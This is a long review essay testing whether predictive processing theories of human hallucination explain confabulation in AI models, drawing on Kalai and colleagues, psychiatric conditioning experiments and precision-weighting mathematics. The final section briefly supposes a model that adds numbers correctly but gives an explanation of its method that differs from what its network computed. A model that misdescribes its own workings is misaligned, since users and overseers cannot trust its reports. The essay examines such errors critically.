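# Predictive processing and confabulation in generative models

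## The argument from brains to models

Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain perceives by guessing the causes of its sensory input and correcting the guess when it is wrong. Several researchers have applied these theories to artificial systems to try to explain why language, vision and speech models produce fluent, confident content that is unsupported. Engineers usually call this hallucination, but the psychiatric term "confabulation" suits text better. To confabulate is to state something confidently, without intending to deceive, when nothing available to the speaker supports it.

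*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers three popular language models gave in May 2025 when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the models searched the web. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2002. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Llama, a model from Meta, answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. All three titles and years were wrong; the dissertation dates from 2001. Yet every answer resembled a correct one, with a believable title, a famous university and a year in the correct decade.

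Telling a model to answer only if it knows the answer did not help much either. The same researchers gave another DeepSeek model this instruction when asking for Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. These are 2025 models, and such failures have since become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

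### How the models work

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains how developers set these weights. They first gather text, mostly from the web. Dolma, one of the few training collections open to inspection, holds three trillion tokens, about 85% of them from web pages. A token is a chunk of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one, and a typical model has a fixed vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. During the long first stage, called pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

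A model's stored knowledge is whatever its weights retained because it helped with prediction, not a set of facts entered one by one. It therefore tends to cover facts better when the training data repeats them. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday or the title of his dissertation wrong, because many documents mention them. Errors are more likely on a fact that appears only once, for example in an obituary.

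The model computes probabilities for the next token, and a program picks one, usually with some randomness. That token joins the context, which is everything the model has received or already written, and the process repeats. During training the preceding text is always genuine, but in use more and more of it is the model's own, so an early mistake stays in the context and later tokens build on it. Once a title begins with "Algebraic", for example, the rest has to fit that word. Generating one token at a time does not explain the whole problem, however. Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and they trace the errors to fitting a model to a distribution of language, whatever order the words come out in.

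Pre-training produces a text predictor, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on example dialogues, collect people's ratings of its answers, and use the ratings to build a reward signal that makes highly rated answers more likely. This removes some errors, including common misconceptions found on the web. But most tests used to compare models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare the resulting model to a student who bluffs in an exam because a guess can gain marks but can't lose them.

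A vision-language model adds an image to the context. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the usual design. Software cuts the picture into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each into a list of numbers. An encoder network then refines each list using the others, so that it carries both local detail and some information about the whole scene. Another learned component, the connector, translates the lists into the format that the language model uses for words, a step that *LatentLens* (2026) sets out formally. The language model receives these "visual tokens" along with the text. Developers train the combined system on captioned pictures to predict the caption. The output is therefore still text, produced one token at a time, and the picture is one of several influences on it. A description may include a fork because forks and plates often appear together in captions,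 even if the picture shows no fork.

### Four premises and a conclusion

Both sides of the comparison depend on the idea of a generative model. In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, the philosopher Andy Clark (2024) explains it as a model that has learned enough of the deep regularities in some data to create plausible new data of the same kind. The data are text for ChatGPT and, on this view, signals from the eyes, ears and other senses for a brain.

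We need three more terms from probability theory. Suppose a man expects his daughter home at six, and at six he hears steps outside. His expectation before he hears the steps is the prior, the sound is the evidence, and his belief after combining the two is the posterior. If the steps are clear and plainly a stranger's, the evidence changes his belief a lot. If they are faint, his belief stays close to the prior, and he may call out his daughter's name even though the steps are the postman's.

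The argument from brains to models then runs as follows.

1. Perception is inference. The brain runs a generative model of the world, and sensory error keeps its guesses in check.
2. People hallucinate when that check is missing or when the brain gives it too little weight.
3. Language and vision models are also generative models, and they combine a prior with an input.
4. Their unsupported content arises when the input is missing or when the model gives it too little weight.

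Therefore predictive processing explains confabulation in models.

The first premise is that perception is the brain's own best guess, kept in check by sensory input, or a "controlled hallucination". In *Perception As Controlled Hallucination*, Clark also describes hallucination as "uncontrolled perception", which is most of the second premise. In the standard form of that premise, given in the review *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences*, hallucinations arise when prior expectations receive too much weight relative to sensory evidence. Reliability, which the theory calls precision, should determine the weighting. The textbook example of losing the sensory check is Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people with failing eyesight see things that are not there.

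*Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) offers some support for the third premise. It studies tasks where the correct response is an improbable string of words and the language model outputs a more probable string instead, which looks very much like a prior overriding an input. Bhatt (2026), in *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asserts the fourth premise almost word for word, treating a document in the context as the model's "sensory data" and hallucination as relying too heavily on priors rather than on that document.

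In the dissertation example, the question was short, legible and complete. The model lacked stored knowledge, which on the usual reading belongs to the prior. The example therefore fits the fourth premise only if "missing input" covers any document that someone could have supplied but did not, such as a search result that would have settled the matter. That is a broad use of "missing", since an eye that has stopped sending signals is a different kind of lack from a document that nobody supplied. A model that contradicts a document it has been given is much closer to what the theory describes, because the evidence is present but the prior outweighs it.

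The four premises, even if true, also don't establish the conclusion. They show only that brains and models fit the same description, and many other things fit it too. A weather service that reports the seasonal average when its instruments fail is also relying on a prior when evidence is missing, but no one would use a theory of the cortex to explain it. The argument still needs to show that whatever does the checking in a brain has a counterpart in a model, and that the counterpart's failure produces the false dissertation title.

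### Who makes the argument

Barros (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, makes the boldest version of the argument. He proposes that hallucination is an inherent feature of intelligence and emerges in any system that predicts and generalises from incomplete data, so a system that never hallucinated would never infer or imagine anything. He ran no experiment, and bases the claim on a comparison of 75 articles, 35 on people and 40 on AI. The comparison sorts errors into sensory, confabulatory, factual and contextual types, and finds that both people and AI systems fill gaps in their information.

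The review's method badly weakens that finding. Barros says it matched each mention of "top-down priors" in the human studies to AI concepts such as "learned patterns". He therefore built the correspondence between brains and models into the coding, so its appearance in the results is not evidence for it. On the claim that hallucination is inevitable, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Barros could fairly answer that such a system is hardly intelligent, but the example separates two abilities that his argument treats as one. A system can form guesses freely and still withhold the ones it cannot support.

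Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, attributes hallucinations to how AI models are built. She argues that the brain checks what it generates against its senses, while most AI models run in one direction, without embedded feedback paths. She therefore proposes systems built from specialist parts for vision, sound and language, in which higher levels send predictions down and lower levels send errors back up. These systems would treat a hallucination as a provisional hypothesis that the next round of checking can reject. The design is attractive, but her paper does not test it. Her one experiment used an existing language model's internal activity on 200 short prompts and tested whether separate analysis tools for four subject areas would find more consistent features than one shared tool. The separate tools did, raising overlap from about 56% to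 71%. The experiment included no feedback loop and did not measure hallucinations, so it provides no evidence for or against her diagnosis.

The most careful statement of the argument comes from psychiatry, in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026), which calls predictive processing a "formal bridge" between human symptoms and machine errors. Its best case is Whisper, OpenAI's system for turning speech into text, which is more likely to invent words when there is no speech or the speaker articulates poorly. Whisper, at least, has a real sensory signal, and in these cases the signal is weak. But the paper also says that the underlying mechanisms differ fundamentally, and that for language models the similarity lies mainly in observable behaviour. Clark, one of the best-known defenders of the first premise, also stops well short of the conclusion. In January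 2024 he wrote that the AIs of the day were deeply unlike brains because they could not act on the world and so could not test their own models of it.

### What "clarify" could mean

These writers would all say that the theory of the brain clarifies what models do, but they mean different things by it.

In the least demanding sense, the comparison between brains and models is a useful picture. "The model filled a gap with its expectations" gives a newcomer a better idea of the dissertation case than "the model lied" or "the model has a bug", and it suggests sensible remedies, such as supplying the document. Such a picture can be good even if brains and networks share no machinery, as long as it doesn't mislead. The word "hallucination" may mislead by suggesting an experience. Kalai and colleagues remark in their first paragraph that the error differs fundamentally from human perceptual hallucination.

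The claim that brains and models share a mechanism is much stronger. It requires the model to have parts that carry expectations, register mismatches with the input, and set how much each mismatch counts, as the theory says parts of the brain do. Researchers would have to find those parts and show that disturbing them changes how often the model confabulates. Similar behaviour cannot establish this. De Boer and colleagues accept this, saying that Whisper shares the logic of prediction under uncertainty without implementing the inference that the theory attributes to brains.

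The theory might also prove useful by making predictions that other accounts do not. This is difficult because an account can explain hallucination in terms of priors without drawing on neuroscience. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), for example, traces hallucination to the frequency of patterns in the pre-training text and defines it as the distance between the model's probabilities for what comes next and those of an ideal predictor. Evidence that models lean towards common phrases supports this account as well as it supports predictive processing.

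Two attempts to draw predictions from the brain theory show how difficult this is. Bhatt built a detector around a quantity he calls uptake, roughly how much the probability of an answer changes when the supporting document is removed. Before any training, the detector, which combines uptake with other signals, ranked a hallucinated answer as more suspect than a faithful one about 80% of the time on a set of 200 examples, where chance would give 50%. The detector may well be useful, but anyone who suspected models of ignoring documents would think of measuring the same thing, with or without the brain theory. Bhatt also makes conflicting predictions in his theoretical discussion. He writes in one passage that a factual answer should show a large divergence between the conditions with and without the document, and in the next that factual output needs only minimal divergence because memory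 and document agree.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, argues more firmly that brains and language models both generate content from prior structure, and that the failure occurs when a system presents such content as if evidence supported it. She infers that telling a model to abstain will be unreliable, since the model's misjudgement of its own support is part of the failure, and that an external check should catch what the instruction misses. She tested this on 50 questions with three OpenAI models. For the two stronger ones, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the instruction alone eliminated unsupported answers, and adding the external check left overall accuracy at 98%. Only the older GPT-3.5-turbo behaved as predicted. Given 100 further questions without supporting text, it answered 38 despite being told to abstain. A simpler explanation for these results,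 which doesn't depend on a comparison with brains, is that weaker models follow instructions less well.

A prediction specific to predictive processing would have to concern how a model weights its input against its prior. If models confabulate for the reason the theory gives for human hallucination, then making an input less reliable, by blurring an image or garbling a document, should shift the output towards the prior by a corresponding amount. A fault in the weighting should also produce confabulation even when the input is clear. The exam account instead predicts that the rate of guessing will change with the penalty for a wrong answer while the input stays the same.

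## How precision weighting works, and whether it explains human hallucinations

The first premise of predictive processing dates back to at least the 1860s, when the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that seeing involves an "unconscious inference". The signals from the eye are compatible with many scenes, and the brain chooses one using what it has learned about the usual causes of such signals. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a simulation of the visual cortex based on this idea. Each level of their network predicted the activity of the level below, and the lower level passed upwards only what the prediction had missed. After training on natural images, some units behaved like certain real neurons, which respond to a short line but fall quiet when the line grows longer. Rao and Ballard proposed that this happens because long lines are common in nature,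 so the higher level predicts the rest of the line and little error remains.

In 2005, Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, extended this scheme to the whole cortex and proposed that hallucinations arise when a strong prior produces a percept without any input. He and others later added action to the scheme and called the result active inference. An animal can reduce its prediction error by changing its guess or by changing its input, for instance by turning its head to look.

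Writers usually trace the phrase "controlled hallucination" to a talk by the computer scientist Ramesh Jain, which the philosopher Rick Grush quoted in 2004. Clark and the neuroscientist Anil Seth made it widely known. In Clark's version, expectations do the "heavy lifting" in perception, and sensory information acts as feedback that corrects them. The phrase therefore means that the brain's model generates the content of experience and the senses constrain it. It does not imply that tables and chairs are unreal, or that people see whatever they expect to see. Big Questions Online's *Is Perception a 'Controlled Hallucination'?*, a report on talks that Seth and Clark gave in Cambridge in June 2017, notes that neither was advancing a radical thesis. The important word is "controlled". If the senses constrain the brain's guess enough, the guess follows the world closely, and "hallucination"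 only describes how the brain arrived at it.

### The update rule

How much control the senses exert depends on precision. The simplest case has a single quantity to estimate, with bell-shaped (Gaussian) uncertainty around both the prior and the input. Suppose that a woman walking at night expects a neighbour's dog to be 20 metres away, and the sound of its bark suggests 30. The prediction error is 10. Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining a prior with evidence, then gives her new estimate:

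posterior mean = prior mean + [sensory precision / (sensory precision + prior precision)] × prediction error

Safavi, Rolland and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual multistability*, write the same rule with variances. The weight on the error is then the prior's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. Because precision is one divided by variance, dividing the top and bottom of their fraction by the product of the two variances gives the fraction above. The precision of the posterior is the sum of the two precisions, so an informative input always leaves her surer than before.

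| Prior precision | Sensory precision | Weight on the error | Posterior mean | Posterior precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 28 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 22 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 22 | 1.25 |

When her hearing is four times as reliable as her expectation, her estimate moves most of the way towards what she hears, to 28 metres. When her expectation is four times as reliable as her hearing, the estimate moves only to 22 metres. If her hearing has zero precision, the estimate stays at 20 metres.

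If the bark really is faint and full of echoes, relying on the prior is reasonable, and 22 may be the best answer available. The error is misjudging the precisions, for example by treating a clear sound as a faint one. According to the second premise, this kind of error causes hallucinations.

The estimate of 22 appears twice in the table because only the ratio of the two precisions affects the mean. Giving the prior too much weight leads to the same wrong estimate as giving the sensory signal too little, although the woman's certainty differs between the two cases. This makes it harder to infer the cause of a hallucination from its content.

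According to the row with zero sensory precision, someone who loses sensory input should keep her old estimate and be no surer of it than before. So the formula explains why a person falls back on an expectation, but not why a vague expectation would become a vivid voice or face.

### Many levels, and an estimate of precision at each

The brain would have to apply this rule at many levels at once. In reading, for example, one level might deal with strokes, others with letters and words, and a higher one with the meaning of the sentence. Each level's current estimate serves as the prior for the level below, and any mismatch goes back up as an error. *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* (Shaw, Sumner and Berndt, 2026) describes the usual proposal for the anatomy, in which neurons in the deep layers of the cortex send predictions down to lower areas and neurons in the superficial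 layers send errors up to higher ones. Precision controls how strongly the error neurons respond. According to *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (Sterzer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), the brain may adjust precision with chemicals such as dopamine and acetylcholine.

The brain has to estimate the precision of each signal. It can use past errors. For example, if the errors from one source have had a variance of 4, that source has a precision of a quarter. It can also use context. *The promise of layer-specific neuroimaging for testing predictive coding theories of psychosis* (Haarsma, Kok and Browning, 2022) gives the example of a rainstorm, which blurs the view and so should make people rely more on what they expect to see. Someone who thinks a friend is out in the rain looking for them will then be more likely to see a figure there. Old experience should get less weight where the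 rules of the environment shift often, so some mathematical models include a top level that estimates how fast things are changing. Shaw and colleagues warn that precision, the estimated reliability of an error signal inside the system, can differ from the confidence people report, which is a judgement about their own decisions.

Haarsma and colleagues review the evidence for this mechanism, which is mixed. Unexpected stimuli produce larger brain responses than expected ones, and omitting an expected stimulus can also produce a response. Expecting a particular stimulus can create activity specific to that stimulus in early sensory areas. In mice, some studies have found separate cells for predictions and mismatches in the primary visual cortex. But Haarsma and colleagues found no good evidence that the error signals come from the cells that project upwards, as the theory requires, and the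 same findings may fit hierarchies that pass different messages between levels.

Safavi and colleagues describe two rival accounts in which perception is inference but doesn't require prediction errors. In one, the brain draws random samples from the posterior and experiences each in turn, which would explain why a drawing of a wire cube seems to flip between two orientations. In the other, levels of the brain's hierarchy exchange beliefs directly, and no neuron computes an error. The first premise is therefore fairly secure as a general claim, but much less secure as an account of how the cortex works. A comparison with language models needs the more specific version, because it depends on what checks the predictions.

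### When the input stops

Charles Bonnet syndrome looks like the case where sensory precision is zero. In 1760, the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet described how his grandfather, nearly blind from cataracts, saw people, birds and buildings that were not there. Patients with the syndrome usually know the images are unreal, whereas patients who confabulate believe what they say.

Losing the input can't be enough to cause such visions, though, since many people who lose their sight never have them, and closing one's eyes does not normally bring them on. Part of the reason is that darkness and silence are usually evidence. A healthy ear in a quiet room reliably signals that nothing is making a sound, so silence can be a high-precision input.

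Benrimoh, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations*, built this into a simulation of voice-hearing. In a simple conversation, the simulated listener could talk or listen while its surroundings alternated between sound and silence. One number set how closely the listener's hearing corresponded to what was there. When that number was high, silence strongly implied that nobody was speaking. As it fell, silence became almost as likely with a voice present as without one, so it gave little evidence that nobody was speaking. The listener inferred a voice that wasn't there only when its hearing was unreliable in this way and it also expected to be spoken to.

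For vision, David Reichert, Peggy Seriès and Amos Storkey proposed a different extra ingredient in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome: Evidence for a Generative Model in the Cortex?* (2013), the known tendency of neurons to adjust their own excitability to bring their average activity back to its usual level. They trained a deep Boltzmann machine, a layered network of on-off units with connections running in both directions between neighbouring layers, on small images of simple shapes or handwritten digits. After training, it could generate similar images by itself. When they blanked out its input, activity fell, but well-formed hallucinations did not appear straight away. Once the units had adjusted their excitability to compensate, the upper layers began to settle into states that represented the shapes they had learned, with the input still blank.

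The delay counts in the model's favour, since visions often begin some time after a patient loses their sight. The usefulness of the adjustment also supports the model. It helps the network keep recognising things when the input is merely degraded, and it overshoots only when the loss is severe.

This is a simulation with small pictures, so it shows that the mechanism could work, but not that it operates in patients. It also supports the second premise less than it first seems to, because a deep Boltzmann machine has no error neurons and no separate estimate of precision. If Reichert and his colleagues are right, Charles Bonnet syndrome is good evidence that the cortex contains a generative model but provides little evidence about precision weighting. The immediate cause of the visions is the slow compensation. A speech recogniser that outputs words when given silence has no equivalent process,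 because its weights stay fixed while it is in use.

### Hallucinations in the laboratory

In most psychiatric cases the senses work, so the second premise holds only if the brain receives the input but gives it too little weight. The best-known test creates the expectation in the laboratory. An experimenter repeatedly pairs two stimuli, such as a light and a tone, then presents only the first. A person who reports the second has had a conditioned hallucination. D. G. Ellson used the method in the 1940s, and there were earlier attempts.

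Results have varied widely. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (Fry, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes an early study in which tones failed to make anyone see the colours paired with them, and a later one in which up to 95% of participants had at least one conditioned hallucination. In another early experiment, the researcher told participants that they would keep their jobs only if they judged the colour of a screen accurately while tones played. These participants reported more hallucinations than those in a similar study without the threat. Fry and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the threat changed what participants saw or only what they were willing to report. The same uncertainty applies to all experiments that use this method.

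In *Pavlovian conditioning–induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) recruited 59 people in four groups, which let them separate the effect of hearing voices from the effect of being ill. Fifteen people had a psychotic illness and heard voices, and 14 had a similar illness but heard none. Another 15 heard voices every day but had no diagnosis and explained the voices in metaphysical terms. The last 15 neither heard voices nor had a diagnosis.

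Each participant listened for a tone hidden in white noise while a checkerboard appeared on a screen. The researchers first measured how loud the tone had to be for that person to detect it. They then ran 12 blocks of 30 trials. In the early blocks, a detectable tone usually accompanied the checkerboard, which taught participants to expect the two together. In later blocks, the tone was more and more often absent or too faint to hear reliably. Participants pressed a button to say whether they had heard the tone, and held the button down longer the surer they were.

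All four groups sometimes reported tones that were not there, but the two voice-hearing groups, whether or not they had a diagnosis, did so significantly more often. The gap appeared only when the tone was absent or so faint that people would detect it about a quarter of the time. The update rule predicts this pattern, since a prior matters most when the input is weak. The voice-hearers were also more confident in their false reports, and people with more severe hallucinations in daily life hallucinated more often in the laboratory.

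The best evidence that participants were hearing something comes from brain scans taken during the task. Areas that responded to real tones were more active when participants reported hearing a tone that wasn't played than when they correctly said there was none. This is hard to explain if people were merely guessing "yes", although vividly imagining a tone could also activate these areas.

To measure the weighting, Powers and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to each participant's answers. Its lowest level represented the belief that a tone was present on a given trial, the middle level the belief that checkerboards go with tones, and the top level the belief about how changeable that link was. A separate quantity, ν (the Greek letter nu), set how much the prior counted relative to the sound. At ν = 1 they count equally, and above 1 the prior counts for more. In the dog example, ν corresponds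 to prior precision divided by sensory precision, so a ν of 4 would give the estimate of 22 metres. Voice-hearers had a higher ν than the other participants, again regardless of diagnosis. The part of the model that converts beliefs into button presses did not differ between groups, which the researchers take as evidence that perception had changed, not just reporting. Participants with psychotic illness, whether or not they heard voices, were slower to recognise that the link between checkerboard and tone was breaking down.

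This is good support for the second premise, but ν is a ratio, so a high value could mean a strong prior or a sensory signal that counts for too little. A standard analysis of the same answers also found that voice-hearers were both readier to say "yes" and worse at telling tones from noise, which would fit a sensory signal that counts for too little.

Later studies have found the link again in larger and less carefully selected samples. Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, tested 447 people online, using pictures of spiders or flowers in place of the checkerboard. They registered in advance two opposite hypotheses about whether spiders would increase or reduce conditioned hallucinations overall, and the results did not clearly support either. But people who scored higher on a questionnaire about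 hallucinations reported more false tones, were more confident in those reports, and weighted their priors more heavily. The association was small. A score one standard deviation higher on the questionnaire went with about an eighth of a standard deviation more weight on the prior. Anxious people relied more on the sound, an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction, even though anxiety and proneness to hallucinations tended to go together. Most of the variation in everyday hallucinations in the general population must therefore have causes other than the weighting.

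### Whose expectation?

Hearing a tone in noise is very different from hearing a voice talk, and in such experiments the experimenter supplies the expectation. Benrimoh and colleagues noted in 2018 that studies had shown people relying on priors, but that most of those priors came from the investigators. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) compared expectations supplied by the experimenter with participants' own. The participants were healthy adults who took part online and filled in a questionnaire about unusual perceptions.

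The researchers distorted short English words by replacing the fine detail of speech with bands of noise. The clearest versions were easy to understand and the most distorted were nearly impossible. In the first experiment, 92 people heard these words mixed with "inverted" ones, whose high- and low-frequency patterns were swapped so that no listener could recognise a word. They had to say whether each sound contained a word. People more prone to hallucinations were worse at telling the two kinds apart and more inclined to say they had heard a word.

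The details fit the theory less well. The difference in telling words from non-words was largest when the sound was clearest, but a strong prior should have the most influence when the sound is poor. This may be partly because nobody could tell the sounds apart at low clarity, which left little room for people to differ. But the readiness to report words differed by about the same amount at every level of clarity, which looks more like a general habit of hearing words than a prior whose influence fades as the sound improves.

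The second experiment tested 98 people. On some trials, a participant heard a badly distorted word while a written word, supposedly a speech-recognition program's guess, appeared on the screen. On other trials, the participant typed their own guess. Then the word played five more times, more clearly each time, and the participant typed what they heard after each. The written hint was right half the time. To make participants' own guesses equally reliable, on half of the trials with typed guesses the researchers played the word the participant had typed instead, distorted in the same way. On the rest they played the original word, which participants had almost never guessed correctly.

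People generally held on to their own wrong guesses longer than to wrong hints, and those prone to hallucinations did so more than others. Wrong hints swayed hallucination-prone people no more than others, and correct hints helped them less. The effects were again small. With a 60-point difference on the questionnaire, about one standard deviation, answers shifted towards the person's own wrong guess by roughly 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1.

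Here, "too much weight on the prior" means too much weight on the person's own prior and too little on correct information from outside. Distrust of the supposed computer program might explain part of the result, and Batkovskyte and colleagues suggest testing that by telling people how accurate the hints are or giving feedback after each trial. They also did not measure anxiety, depression or cognitive ability. In an older study, hallucination-prone people gained more than others from seeing a clear picture before a degraded version of it. Batkovskyte and colleagues reconcile the findings by suggesting that such people do use outside information when it is plainly reliable. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the fact.

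### The opposite theory

Many researchers have also used predictive processing to argue the reverse, that the senses have too much influence because priors are too imprecise, sensory signals are too precise, or both. Sterzer and colleagues call this the canonical account of psychosis. On this account, ordinary events keep producing large errors and seem to need an explanation, which the patient may find in a delusion.

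There is evidence for it. Many visual illusions depend on priors, and people with schizophrenia are less susceptible to some of them. Most people who look at the inside of a hollow mask see a face bulging towards them, because the expectation that faces are convex overrides the visual input. People with schizophrenia more often see the mask as hollow. They are also worse at following a moving target smoothly with their eyes, but better when it changes course unpredictably, and they suppress the sensations caused by their own movements less than other people do.

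Trusting the senses too much could produce a voice that nobody else hears because, on the usual account, the "input" is the patient's own inner speech. When someone speaks, the brain sends a copy of the command to its hearing areas so that they can predict the sound and respond to it less. If this also happens with silent speech, and the prediction is imprecise, the person's own verbal thought is surprising and seems to come from somebody else. The evidence for this is patchy. According to *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis*, some studies link faulty copies of speech commands to the severity of hallucinations, but "by no means consistently".

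If this account is right, the brain gives its input too much weight when people hear many of these hallucinated voices, so the second premise is wrong about them. Researchers have tried several ways to account for both kinds of finding.

Sterzer and colleagues suggest that weak and strong priors may coexist, with weak ones at low levels of processing, which deal with simple sensory features, and strong ones at high levels, which deal with words and meanings. Haarsma and colleagues credit Rick Adams and co-workers with proposing that weak priors are a lasting trait of people with schizophrenia, and that hallucinations begin when the brain overcompensates by strengthening them. Safavi and colleagues distinguish between kinds of prior. Most people tend to see a wire cube as if from above, probably because of long experience, and people with schizophrenia show this bias less. But when experimenters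 gave people a new expectation about which way an ambiguous sphere was rotating, those with more severe psychotic symptoms followed it more. Both faults could also contribute to a single hallucinated voice. The auditory system may expect speech strongly enough to hear it in noise, while a faulty prediction of the person's own inner speech makes the voice seem to belong to someone else.

Circular inference, the account without error neurons, proposes a different mechanism. When levels of the brain exchange beliefs, each has to subtract the message it just sent the other. Otherwise that message comes back and counts as new evidence. Suppose a faint noise makes the odds three to one that someone is speaking. Counting the noise twice gives odds of nine to one, and counting it three times gives 27 to one. This explains how weak evidence could lead to strong conviction, which the simple update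 rule did not. Evidence and prior beliefs can both be overcounted in this way. In one reasoning task that Safavi and colleagues describe, people with schizophrenia overcounted the evidence in front of them more than other participants did, while both groups overcounted their prior beliefs to a similar extent. That result fits poorly with the strong priors found in the conditioning experiments, though a reasoning task may reveal little about hearing.

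### Could any result count against the theory?

The theory can now explain almost anything. Haarsma and colleagues, who work within it, say that its models of psychosis are "insufficiently constrained". They describe four possible imbalances. Evidence of weak priors could come from imprecise priors or overly precise sensory signals, and evidence of strong priors from overly precise priors or imprecise sensory signals. Because the hierarchy has several levels, each with its own precision, a researcher can explain the same behaviour in many ways.

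The review by Shaw and colleagues shows how easily these explanations can be confused. It attributes hallucinations to excessive weight on priors, but supports this with simulations in which "reducing" the precision of priors relative to sensory evidence produces something like hallucinations. It also cites an analysis of brain recordings in which people with schizophrenia had weaker top-down connections from the frontal to the visual cortex and failed to strengthen them when stimuli became predictable. The review treats this as the expected result of impaired predictive machinery, but stronger connections would also have fitted that description.

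Crippen (2026), in *Errors or Adaptations?*, extends the complaint to psychiatry in general. A trauma survivor who expects danger and takes care to avoid it will repeatedly find that no danger comes. Under the theory, this is a persistent prediction error and therefore a sign of disorder, yet the expectation may be the reason nothing happened. Crippen argues that the theory becomes harder to falsify if disorders can come with accurate or inaccurate predictions, and if those predictions can cause illness or result from it.

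Defenders reasonably reply that predictive processing is a framework, and that a single experiment can rarely confirm or refute a framework. An experiment can refute a specific model built within it, if the model's proponents specify in advance which part has gone wrong and what should follow. Sterzer and colleagues accept that a theory able to explain everything would be of little use, but argue that theirs links faults in particular components to particular kinds of symptom.

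Haarsma and colleagues want to tell the four imbalances apart by scanning the layers of the cortex separately, which powerful scanners can now do because they resolve differences of less than a millimetre. Signals from the senses arrive mainly in the middle layers, while signals from higher areas arrive in the deep and superficial ones. In principle, a scan during a hallucination could therefore show whether top-down signals were unusually strong or bottom-up signals unusually weak. Participants' button presses can't distinguish the two if both produce the same ratio. In 2022 the technique was still at an early stage.

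In *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025) simulated a listener who decides whether a signal is present and learns from feedback about what to expect. They then altered the simulated listener in ten ways. Four of the alterations reproduced two well-established findings about people prone to hallucinations, that they report signals more readily and that they are more confident when they report one that isn't there. Making the sensory input noisier reproduced only the second finding. Slow learning, which Buck and colleagues treat as equivalent to a strong prior, reproduced neither on its own. It reproduced both when the listener also began with a bias towards expecting a signal, because slow learning kept feedback from correcting that bias.

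A critic could object that a strong prior is not quite the same as slow learning. A person might learn about the world at a normal speed but give that knowledge too much weight each time they use it, which is closer to what ν measures. Still, the exercise shows that versions of the theory can fail, and Buck and colleagues have designed a task to distinguish between the four that did not. The task varies the chance of a signal and the reward for saying "yes" independently, so that a listener who expects a signal will behave differently from one who merely gains by reporting it.

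These simulations are consistent only with a narrower version of the strong-prior theory than the second premise. To produce the right pattern, the listener had to expect a signal from the start and fail to learn otherwise. Noisy input alone was not enough, and neither was a stubborn prior with no particular content. Similarly, anyone who says that a language model confabulated because its prior outweighed its input needs to explain what the prior predicted and why the input did not correct it.

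## Hallucination, confabulation and plain error

The people in the conditioning experiments heard tones that nobody had played. A language model that gives a false dissertation title has not misperceived the question, so its error may resemble a different human failing. If so, a theory of hallucination may not apply to the error, even if the theory explains well why people hear voices and see visions.

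### Five terms

*How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) starts from a standard definition of hallucination as a perceptual experience without a sensory stimulus. Engineers use the word much more broadly. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) quotes a common technical definition, content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and says the term now covers a vast array of failures. Pantsar and Fabry cite computer scientists who were using the word for machine-written text in 2020, although *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, credits a New York Times reporter with first applying it to chatbots in February 2023.

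A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen, or that happened differently. De Boer and colleagues give the example of eyewitnesses who "remember" shattered glass after someone asks how fast the cars were going when they smashed into each other.

Confabulation overlaps with false memory. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) defines confabulation as statements or actions that unintentionally conflict with a patient's history, background, and present and future situation. Psychologists and philosophers also use the word when healthy people give sincere but poorly supported reasons for their choices or moral judgements.

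A liar wants the listener to believe a statement that the liar thinks is false. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit, in which the speaker doesn't care whether the statement is true. A dinner guest who talks at length about a film she has never seen is bullshitting, even if everything she says happens to be true.

### Four false answers

Suppose a model cites a journal article that does not exist. A second describes a photograph of a plate and mentions a fork that isn't there. A third summarises a company report in which profits fell, and writes that they rose. A fourth adds 47 and 38 correctly and, when asked how, describes adding the units and carrying the one, although its network computed 85 in another way.

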